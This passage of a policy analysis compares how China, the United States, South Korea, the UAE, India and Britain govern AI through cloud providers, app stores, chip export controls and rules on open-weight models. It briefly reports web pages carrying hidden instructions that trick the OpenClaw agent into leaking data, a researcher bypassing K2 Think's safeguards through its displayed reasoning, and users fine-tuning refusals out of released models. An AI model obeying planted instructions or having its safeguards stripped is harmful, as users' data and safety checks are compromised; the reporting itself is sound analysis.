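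An owner whose company is removed from the register can also try to register again under a new name. Some older parts of the telephone network cannot carry the signatures, so a call can lose its signature on the way.

One careless provider would matter much more for a weakest-link risk in AI than it does for robocalls. A robocall also has to pass through a carrier to do harm, whereas a person can run an AI model on an offline computer.

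### OpenClaw and Chinese cloud providers

In early 2026 Chinese officials faced OpenClaw, an AI agent with no obvious company to regulate. It is free and open-source, and it can read a user's messages, open files and run commands on a computer. It spread quickly in China.

Officials began by warning the public. AI Safety in China reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database flagged risky versions of the agent on 5 February. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about malicious plug-ins and about instructions hidden in web pages, which could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the state security ministry published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". Discussion of it drew over a million views on one social network.

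A warning changes behavior only if users read it and know what to do. The AI Industry Alliance, the trade body behind the Chinese safety commitments of 2024, therefore focused on cloud providers, collecting examples of good practice from them and running security tests. TC260, the standards committee, drafted a guide to installing, using and removing OpenClaw that also covers choosing a cloud service.

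Cloud providers were a sensible target because a provider that offers a ready-made installation chooses the version, the default settings and how much of the machine the agent can access. One correction by the provider can therefore protect thousands of customers who would never have made it themselves. Safer defaults would probably have protected most of the exposed Ollama servers found in 2025.

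The alliance could reach only cloud installations of OpenClaw, and many people run it on their own computers. The alliance's work was also voluntary. Cloud providers earn more when agents use more computing time, so they have reason to make OpenClaw safe but little reason to discourage its use. There is no public data on how many installations became safer.

### App stores and registration

China's deep-synthesis rules require app stores to verify that an app has completed any safety assessment and filing it needs. A store that finds a violation must refuse the app, issue a warning, suspend it or remove it. Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 also require stores to ask whether an app generates content with AI and to check how it labels the results.

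Around August 2023, when China's rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Many relied on foreign models, such as OpenAI's, that had not been filed with Chinese regulators. Because Apple could remove all the apps at once, officials did not have to find each developer, some of whom were abroad.

A store can easily check a filing number, but this confirms only that some model passed the content tests at some point. The store normally cannot tell whether an app still sends its users' questions to the model named in the filing, since the developer can change that on its own server without updating the app. Web services can reach users without a store. The 14,000 rule-breaking AI products in the 2026 campaign suggest that many got past the stores or were never distributed through them.

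### Remote use of American chips

The United States has used chips to control computing in other countries. In October 2022 it began restricting sales of advanced chips to China, but the restrictions left a large gap. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia.

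BIS narrowed the gap in steps. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales to China of some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Chinese buyer had to vet its own customers so that no banned user could reach the chips remotely. American officials were therefore relying on Chinese companies to police other Chinese companies, and could hardly check whether they did. Guidance in May confirmed that chips for Chinese-owned companies needed a licence anywhere in the world. It let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using the chips they had but, as Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out, did not define the term.

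The rule of 19 November 2026 went further, with the stated aim of stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

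Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. If each chip performed a typical 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 760 of them would need a little over a year to reach the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The rule therefore allows Chinese companies to run modest projects abroad but not to train a leading model quickly.

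The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated data centres. Using all ten to train one model might count as linking them, but using them to answer customers' questions separately probably would not. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than everyday use.

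The rule works by threatening to restrict future chip supplies. American officials have little direct authority over a Malaysian data centre, but its owner will want more American chips next year. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also covers changes in how chips are used after they arrive. It adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes many American-owned buyers.

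The rule depends heavily on what the supplier knows. Under American export law, a supplier counts as knowing something if it is aware that it is highly probable, so it cannot claim ignorance by not asking. But a Chinese company can rent computing power through a foreign firm that hides the connection, and the chip maker may never deal with the final customer. It is too early to say how well the rule works.

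The rule also does not make any Chinese model safer. It applies to customers based on where they are headquartered, regardless of whether they test their models. If it succeeds, Chinese developers will train less capable models or train them later, which may reduce some risks. A safety rule could use the same mechanism, for example by granting licences to data centres whose large customers submit to testing.

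### Which measures suit companies, governments and platforms

*Beyond Training* compares what different authorities can do once a model is in use. It lists twenty measures, such as counting each customer's requests, filtering answers and switching a model off, and finds that commercial platforms already use some version of fifteen of them. It also rates how useful each measure would be under four arrangements.

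| Who is in charge | Primary measures | Supporting measures | Irrelevant or impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, voluntarily | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| One government, by law | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Several governments, by agreement | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| Cloud platforms and model marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Companies acting voluntarily have one primary measure, which is to let outsiders read a model's written reasoning. A government can also require companies to meter use, identify customers, control access to each deployment, filter answers, limit where models run, limit how fast customers can use them and keep an off-switch. Platforms can do all seven of these, and can also restrict what agents may do, isolate the tools that agents use and sign records of agents' actions. The last three measures all concern agents, which supports the Chinese alliance's choice of cloud providers in the OpenClaw case.

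Voluntary action scores low partly because of how the paper defines self-regulation. Three measures need an independent body to vouch for technical proof of what a system ran, and the paper rates them impossible because its definition excludes such a body. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors, so it might score somewhat better. One author assigned all the ratings in the table and nobody checked them, and counting the measures gives an off-switch the same weight as a usage meter. The broad ranking still seems reasonable, since platforms control the machines that the other authorities can only write rules about.

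The ratings are also based on an adversary of ordinary skill. The paper describes thirteen of the twenty measures as adequate against an unsophisticated user, but none against a state that runs models on its own hardware.

### Computing that no intermediary controls

Some of the largest American developers do not depend on another company's cloud. A duty on cloud providers to check their customers would put a separate company between the regulator and OpenAI or Anthropic, but for Google, Meta and SpaceX, the cloud provider and the developer would mostly be the same corporate group. This fits the prediction that controlling intermediaries adds little in a concentrated ecosystem.

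In China the gain could be larger, because many more developers rent from a few domestic clouds. But China's rules do not bind foreign clouds, and US rules do not bind Chinese ones, so a developer that fails a check in one country can look for a provider in another.

Developers can replace chips, but less easily than a cloud contract. Export controls cannot recall chips that customers already have, and older chips below the performance limits remain useful for running and modifying AI systems. Huawei sells AI chips that need no American licence. Each new American restriction gives Chinese developers another reason to buy them, so controls that work now may reach fewer developers later. Beijing could also use Huawei as an intermediary, since it can easily instruct a domestic chip maker whose customers include a growing share of Chinese developers.

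### Blocking too much, and policing competitors

An intermediary that is penalised for serving the wrong customer, but not for refusing the right one, will refuse too many. The telephone rules tend to create this incentive. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Requires All Voice Providers to Implement STIR/SHAKEN* (2020) describes a safe harbour that protects carriers from liability when they block lawful calls by mistake. Carriers might have blocked very few calls without this protection, but it leaves the harm from their mistakes with lawful callers, such as a clinic whose reminder never arrives.

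A blocked call usually does little harm, but a start-up that loses its computing power may have to close. A data-centre owner in Singapore who is unsure about the November rule may find it simplest to turn away every customer with a Chinese connection, including companies far below the threshold. Anthropic was similarly cautious in June 2026, when it switched off two models for every customer. Clear criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would reduce this harm.

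Intermediaries may also compete with the companies they police. Google's cloud runs its own filter for child abuse images on pictures customers send to Anthropic's models, in addition to Anthropic's checks, according to *Beyond Training*. Few people would object to that filter, but Google also keeps the prompts and responses of customers who use its rival's most powerful models, and a wider duty to monitor would give it more of this information. In China, Alibaba leads the AI cloud market and sells models that compete with those of its smaller customers.

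The large American carriers had a similar interest when they asked for stricter rules on small providers. The evidence supported them, but the rules they wanted also raised their competitors' costs. The FCC limited this danger by keeping the power to remove companies from the register. AT&T must refuse calls from a company that is not on the register, but it cannot remove one itself. In AI, cloud providers mostly decide whom to suspend under their own terms of service, and a developer who thinks the decision was unfair has no regulator to appeal to.

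## Open-weight models and export registration

A cloud provider can suspend a customer who misuses an AI model, but if the weights are public, the customer can take the same model to another provider or run it at home. Publishing weights therefore changes the structure a regulator faces, from one developer who runs the model and can watch, correct or withdraw it to an unknown number of people running it, many of them abroad.

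*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Hugging Face users have published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its own models on Qwen.

Releasing a model's weights reduces the reach of a rule that binds only the developer. Suppose the developer handles all use of its model before release and obeys the rule with probability 0.95, so reach is 0.95. After release, the developer handles 30 per cent of use, ten large hosting companies handle 50 per cent, and people running the model on their own machines account for the other 20 per cent. Reach falls to 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. Extending the rule to the ten hosts, with the same compliance, raises it to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. But most of the people who want to avoid supervision are probably among those using their own machines.

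### What officials can still reach

A single order can cover every copy of a model only before the model is released. After that, officials can ask a hosting site to remove the files, but existing copies remain. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a middle path between open and closed models, points out that users can also bypass a released model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new examples.

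Officials can also regulate the companies that run large models for others. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) is more hostile to export controls but agrees that firms providing access to models are often well placed to act.

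A model's size can make its use easier to control. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte, so a single working copy needs at least 25 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that many, so most users would have to rent them from a company that a government can regulate. However, 25 chips is far below the roughly 760 H100s at which the American remote-access rule of November 2026 begins to apply, and the provider may not know which model is running. This control also doesn't reach smaller models that fit on one office computer, because their users don't need to rent chips.

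### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has more than two trillion parameters and ranked first on a leaderboard for front-end web development, based on blind tests by developers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

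For those eleven days, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 in stages, delaying the weights. A delay gives outsiders time to test a model and defenders time to repair their software. It reduces risk only if somebody uses that time and the developer is willing to withhold the weights after a bad result.

British and American government testers examined K3's hacking abilities and rated the top Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive hacking, according to Webster (2026), *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. This is some reassurance about K3, though not about its successors. It is also more useful than knowing how often K3 refuses dangerous requests, because users can train the refusals away. Before an open release, testers need to know what the model can do without its safeguards.

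In Washington, discussion moved towards banning open-weight models based on their country of origin, or labelling them with it. According to an essay in Tech Policy Press, some officials suggested they would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, and one idea was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents them out. The Tech Policy Press essay also argues that a ban would be a terrible idea, but that there is no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk.

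The government would have needed new rules for most of this. A regulation of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Requiring a licence to publish weights might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. The Commerce Department had stopped Anthropic's closed models in June with one letter, but it had no comparable way to stop a Chinese model that anyone could download.

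Beijing had begun to consider limits before K3 appeared. By early July, the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that they discussed whether to limit foreign downloads of model weights while letting foreigners use the models as a service. On 17 July, the day after K3's release, Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability" in a speech in Shanghai. Webster reads this as a sign that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

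Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open models, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach people. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a more likely trigger. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, since most people lack the computing power to threaten national security and the United States already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for harms that require thousands of copies of a model, but weaker for a harm that needs only one. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per chip, renting 25 H100s would cost $75 an hour, which a criminal group could easily afford.

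### The announcement of 16 October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposed additions to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It also ordered companies, starting that day, to register before exporting anything on the proposed list.

The draft catalogue adds 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out the AI entries. A licence would be necessary for the technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

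- training with at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

The draft would also restrict advanced agents, the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and the technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. It would ban the export of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and of models that are trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category, and then offered as a service.

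The ministries named no models. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in the magazine South Reviews, lists three with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks among the top ten, so it meets the third test. The three alternative tests make evasion harder, because a developer that cut its model to 1.9 trillion parameters would still need a licence if the model performed well enough.

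The treatment of a restricted model would depend on how it reaches the foreign user.

| Route to a foreign user | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Online interface, app, website or software service | Outside the model export controls |
| Small version running on the user's own device | Outside the model export controls |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| New publication of weights | Automatic licence |
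| Copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Other local installation abroad | Ordinary licence |

The commerce ministry excludes online access on the grounds that it does not move the restricted technology from China to another country. The exclusion also makes sense for safety, since the developer can still monitor requests and block a customer.

The automatic licence for new open releases is harder to justify on safety grounds. According to Xinhua, the ministry intends to grant approval almost as soon as the company reports. A developer needs an ordinary licence to install its model on one foreign bank's servers, even though officials would know who has the copy, but gets automatic approval to release the same model to everyone in the world. Kimi K3 needs neither licence because its weights were public before October.

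The ministries had issued no final catalogue by 28 October, and the public had until 15 November to comment. The registration duty applies regardless of the outcome of the consultation and continues until a revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that a company had begun but not finished by 16 October, according to the text reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Registration is not a licence, so it does not in itself involve a formal decision by officials about each model.

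### Two registrations within a week

DeepSeek and MiniMax had both completed the registration steps for publishing models openly and licensing them abroad by 22 October, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day. The registration covers some of its recent models and some it has yet to release, according to Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026).

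Companies mainly gained legal certainty. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses told Cailian Press that smaller firms had previously had to guess what the law allowed, so they had held back abroad. A securities analyst expected the registrations to reassure foreign customers who had been waiting to see whether Chinese models were a legal risk.

Registration gives officials information. Yuyuan Tantian describes its purpose as learning about demand for exports in advance. The information about MiniMax's unreleased models is the most useful, because officials can still stop those models. But neither company is known to have changed or delayed a model because of registration. In the sum for reach, c is 1 for both companies, but p may still be close to zero.

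### Safety, protection or bargaining

The commerce ministry presents the draft partly as a safety measure, meant to keep AI under human control and prevent tools for writing malicious code from reaching criminals or hostile groups. The ban on exporting such tools fits that aim. The three tests for large models fit it less well, since a model can meet or miss all of them whether or not it could help someone make a pathogen. A company can also get an automatic licence without passing a test for dangerous abilities.

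Protecting valuable technology explains more of the text than safety does. The solar entries and most of the chip design entries have little to do with AI safety. Cui Fan, a trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), says updating the catalogue can prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology.

Rong traces part of the motive to Manus, a Chinese start-up that built a popular AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Beijing could evidently stop such a sale without the new catalogue, but it intervened only after the staff and technology had left. A register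 of planned exports could have warned it earlier.

Beijing can treat open releases leniently and still protect some of its technology. Publishing a model gives away its weights, but the developer's training methods, data and unpublished models stay private, and the draft would make those harder to sell or move. Open releases also benefit China because developers abroad improve the models for free and domestic chip makers can adapt their products to them. A manager at Zhipu said that Americans "just don't accept" paid online access from a Chinese company, so Zhipu had to publish its weights to enter the US market.

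The bargaining explanation is that Beijing wanted a power it could use later. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is showing it can stop the outflow of models, without yet doing so. An automatic licence suits this purpose because officials can make it slower or conditional without creating a new procedure. The threat would apply only to future models, because foreign users can keep the copies they have. It could still give Beijing considerable leverage when the best models keep their lead for only a few months.

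The timing gives this explanation some support. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, described both governments as tightening their hold on advanced AI before their planned dialogue. The draft appeared about a month after they arranged that dialogue. However, Chinese officials started work on the draft in the first half of 2026, before K3's release and the American threats that followed. The ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. Any government would probably say that either way, but China has revised the catalogue several times since 2001.

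The published text looks mostly like a measure to protect technology, though it also includes some specific safety bans and keeps useful bargaining power in reserve. Officials could quite easily strengthen it as a safety measure by requiring a test for dangerous abilities before granting the automatic licence.

### Why the rule covers only the largest models

China already requires its many developers to file even small public chatbots, so an export rule that covers only a handful of models is a change of method. One reason for the change is that the two rules address different problems. A minor chatbot can spread forbidden political content at home, but few foreign governments or companies would care about losing access to it. Only the best models matter for protecting technology and for bargaining, and few Chinese developers have them.

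The choice of tests also reflects China's shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. If that is roughly right, few Chinese developers have enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and a rule based on computation alone, like California's, might have covered almost none of them. The tests for parameters and ranking can apply to models trained with less computation.

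Unlike a fixed compute threshold, the ranking test also adjusts as models improve. It covers only the top ten models on each evaluation, however many exist, so the workload stays small. The disadvantage is that a developer cannot know during training whether its model will be in the top ten at the time of export, and a rival's release can change the ranking overnight.

Large companies helped shape these limits. Yuyuan Tantian reports that officials consulted leading firms beforehand and that the final draft reflected many of their concerns. Lawyers who took part said officials had adjusted some of the AI entries over several months to follow developments in the industry. This process probably made the tests more practical and may also explain why the terms for open publication are so lenient.

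Several Chinese scholars had proposed stricter treatment. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would file basic open-source technology with a regulator, submit frontier technology to export controls and a security assessment, and in principle not publish technology central to national security. Huang Li proposed banning publication of any weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems.

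The October draft resembles Chen's tiers but is looser in the middle tier, where an automatic licence replaces the security assessment. Huang's proposal is closer to what a weakest-link risk requires because it depends on a model's capabilities, not its size. It would also take much more work, since officials would have to finish testing models from many developers, including small ones that modify other people's weights, before the models are first uploaded.

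Yuyuan Tantian argues that this kind of testing is becoming easier. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but evaluating one takes far fewer, and open weights let researchers around the world look for faults. A country with many universities and public laboratories could therefore have many capable testers. They would be most useful before the weights are published, because a fault found afterwards remains in every copy whose owner does not repair it.

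## Whether structure or political system explains the differences

The United States and China differ in political system as well as in who builds their AI, so either difference could explain any contrast between them. American companies can sue their government, as Anthropic did, and voters can replace it. Chinese companies have little hope of stopping an agency in court, and the Communist Party faces no rival in elections.

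A simple equation makes the difficulty plain. Suppose a lever's reach R depends on structure S (1 if concentrated, 0 if dispersed) and political system P (1 if voters can remove the government, 0 if they cannot):

R = a + bS + cP

Subtracting a lever's reach in China from its reach in the United States gives b + c, the combined effect of structure and political system. If the lever reached 0.7 of the risky activity in the United States and 0.4 in China, then b + c = 0.3. Structure might account for all of that difference or none of it, or it might add 0.5 while the political system subtracts 0.2. More detail about the same two countries cannot separate the two effects.

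Comparing other countries that have similar political systems but different AI ecosystem structures gives an estimate of the effect of structure, while comparing countries with similar structures but different political systems gives an estimate of the effect of the political system. Comparisons within one country, such as between China's state and township coal mines, also hold the political system fixed, but few such comparisons exist yet for AI.

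| | Few domestic developers | Many developers | Mostly foreign-owned developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters can remove the government | South Korea, United States | India | United Kingdom |
| Voters cannot | United Arab Emirates | China | |

The categories are rough. India has many small developers but far fewer very large models than China, and South Korea's leading developers are well behind America's.

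### South Korea: a contest and a threshold

Large business groups dominate South Korean AI. LG and SK both own leading developers, and Naver runs the main domestic search engine. In June 2025 the science ministry began a contest to produce a national model that performs at least 95 per cent as well as the world's best. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ministry had cut the field from five teams to three: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. Two are meant to remain after the final round.

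The winners get computing power. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the ministry dropped another start-up, Motif, in the August round, even though its model ranked tenth in the world on one index and first outside the United States and China. Expert and user assessments made up 60 of the 100 points, and officials thought Motif's model was less practical to use.

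A contest like this gives officials strong influence over the teams, because each team is eager to please the ministry. Officials could have made tests for dangerous abilities a condition of staying in the contest. The published scoring had no separate category for such tests, although the ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management.

South Korea also has a general law, the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP count as "high-performance" and that their operators may have to manage risks throughout the systems' lives. But *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government believed no model anywhere met the criteria when the law took effect. Epoch AI had counted two models above 10^26 FLOP by April 2025, so either computation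 is not the only criterion or officials doubted Epoch's estimates.

The penalties are light. A company that ignores a corrective order can be fined at most 30 million won ($20,300), about a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation. The government also promised not to investigate or fine anyone for at least a year. The duties still apply, as the lawyer Lee Keun-woo points out in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a column on the law's separate rules for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending.

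The state's subsidy alone is too small to take a developer over the state's threshold of 10^26 operations. Each team receives about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. If each chip performs 9 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 1,000 of them would need about three and a half years to reach the threshold. The teams have other chips too, but for now c is probably 0 for every South Korean developer under this part of the law.

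South Korea may soon create the kind of developer its law was written for. The government has budgeted 4.7 trillion won (about $3.2 billion) to invest in a separate "frontier AI" project, and plans to invite bids in December 2026 and choose whom to fund around February 2027 (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). The project would supply more than 10,000 chips, which at the same speed would reach 10^26 operations in a little over four months.

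The vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, said that companies and experts agreed on concentrating resources. He told reporters that matching America's richest companies was unrealistic but that a model close to China's best was a reasonable goal (Ahn, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). Part of the motive is fear of being cut off. Ha Jung-woo, who runs the president's AI council day to day, warned that controls like the June directive against Anthropic could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

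Ha used to run Naver Cloud's AI centre, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, ran LG AI Research until 2025. A small industry thus supplies both the contestants and the people who oversee them, and Stigler would expect capture under that condition. Their past jobs are not evidence of favouritism, however, and Naver lost in the first round.

Elected politicians have pushed back a little. Bae told a parliamentary hearing in October that the ministry had first planned to give the frontier project to the contest's two winners, but switched to an open call to avoid favouring particular companies. An opposition member still objected that a company with 16 trillion won of public and private capital could become a privileged monopoly (Seo, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). Officials have not yet decided whether to set up a single company. If they do, and private investors put in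 the expected 11 trillion won on equal terms, the state would own about 30 per cent, enough to ask for a board seat and safety reports.

For 2027, the ministry plans to allocate over 6 trillion won to performance and infrastructure and under 30 billion won to safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1, according to Park (2026) in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. South Korea has had an AI Safety Institute since November 2024, but the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the wider preparations for the law as insufficient.

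The rules are still unsettled. In November a lawyer, Kang Ji-won, complained that it was unclear who had which duties and who would pay when an AI agent caused an accident (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). A bill introduced in August would let the state designate high-risk models, much as the European Commission can (Ahn, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*). But the AI council decided on 6 November that new rules for companies should mostly clarify existing duties rather than add to them. It also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national plan (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*).

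### The United Arab Emirates: the state as developer

In the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, the state founded most of the organisations that build advanced AI. Abu Dhabi's government set up the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. A sovereign wealth fund owns shares in G42, the country's largest AI company. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser and the president's brother.

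A government in this position has little need for a licensing law. This one published a non-binding charter of twelve AI principles in 2024 and has otherwise relied mainly on ownership and appointments. The value of c is 1 for the country's own leading developers.

Ownership has not made those developers behave alike. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute both signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. G42 published its safety framework the following February, but Zhang, Kodama and colleagues found that the institute was one of eight signatories without one. In September 2025 the university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model that displayed its reasoning steps to users. A security researcher used those steps to get around its safeguards within hours.

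In South Korea, a close comparison, Naver and Samsung signed the same commitments. Naver published a framework, but Samsung was also among the eight without one. A monarchy that controlled its two signatories did no better on this promise than a democracy whose signatories were private. Two companies on each side are far too few to prove anything, but the result does not support the idea that state ownership alone secures compliance.

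The US government has set the strictest conditions on Emirati AI. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, under an assurance agreement backed by the US and UAE governments. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. These conditions protect chips and technology from diversion but do little to ensure that anyone tests the models.

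K2 Think also shows that a state can own a developer without controlling all of a model's training. Its makers built it on an open-weight model from Alibaba, so the state controlled the last stage of training but not the first.

### India: many developers and a retreat from permission

India has tried something close to licensing. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to the public. Start-up founders and investors protested at once. A minister said the advice was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups, and on 15 March the ministry withdrew the permission requirement.

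The guidelines that followed in November 2025 recommended against a separate AI law for the time being. They rely instead on existing laws, voluntary measures and a safety institute that works as a network of universities and laboratories. By then the government was also funding the development of models. Its IndiaAI Mission offered cheap access to about 38,000 chips and had chosen twelve organisations to support, including the start-up Sarvam and a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

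The government has been much firmer with intermediaries. Rules in force since 20 February 2026 require platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video, and to remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order, down from 36. A few large platforms carry most of this material, whoever made it. This focus on platforms fits the prediction that controlling intermediaries is more useful in a dispersed ecosystem. The rules do not address weakest-link risks that bypass social networks.

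China is a better comparison for India than the United States is. China and India both have many developers, and officials in both countries wanted to approve chatbots before release. Structure therefore cannot explain why China's regulator has completed more than 1,200 filings while India's gave up after two weeks. Indian founders could embarrass a minister in public a few weeks before a general election, and the ministry had no network of provincial offices ready to examine applications. The first reason is about the political system, but the second is about administrative capacity, which a democracy could also build.

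### The United Kingdom: testing by consent

Britain's best-known AI developer, DeepMind, has been foreign-owned since Google bought it in 2014. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) judge in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight.

British governments chose to regulate the use of AI through existing bodies, such as the data protection and financial regulators, rather than regulate the technology itself. This suits a country that uses more advanced AI than it builds. However, Ritchie and colleagues record mostly political reasons for the choice. After Britain left the EU, Boris Johnson's government wanted to benefit economically from its freedom to write different rules, and called its approach "pro-innovation". The government admitted in its 2021 strategy that several regulators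 might contradict one another or leave companies with overlapping duties.

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and it had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. It cannot compel a company to hand over an unreleased model, so its influence depends on being useful to companies. OpenAI said in 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards and that some had led to fixes. The institute could therefore bring about safety changes without any law, at least at a company that wanted the help. Testers did not need Moonshot's consent to test Kimi K3 because its weights were public, but they had no way to make Moonshot act on the results.

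Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but by December 2026 the party had not introduced a bill. Britain's shortage of domestically owned developers only partly excuses this, because Google DeepMind still has its headquarters and many of its staff in London. Britain's Online Safety Act also already covers foreign services. South Korea, which depends on American models too, put them under its AI law. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to assess their compliance before they launch there.

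South Korea and Britain differ less in practice than in law. South Korea's frontier safety law covered no models when it took effect, while Britain has examined dozens of models without such a law.

### The case for convergence

The United States and China may differ less in how they govern AI than most accounts assume. In *Techno-Federalism*, an article in the Harvard National Security Journal, Wu argues that industry is causing the two countries to converge on a fragmented approach. Wu objects to treating their rivalry as a contest between democracy and autocracy because this leaves out local governments and private companies, which do much of the governing.

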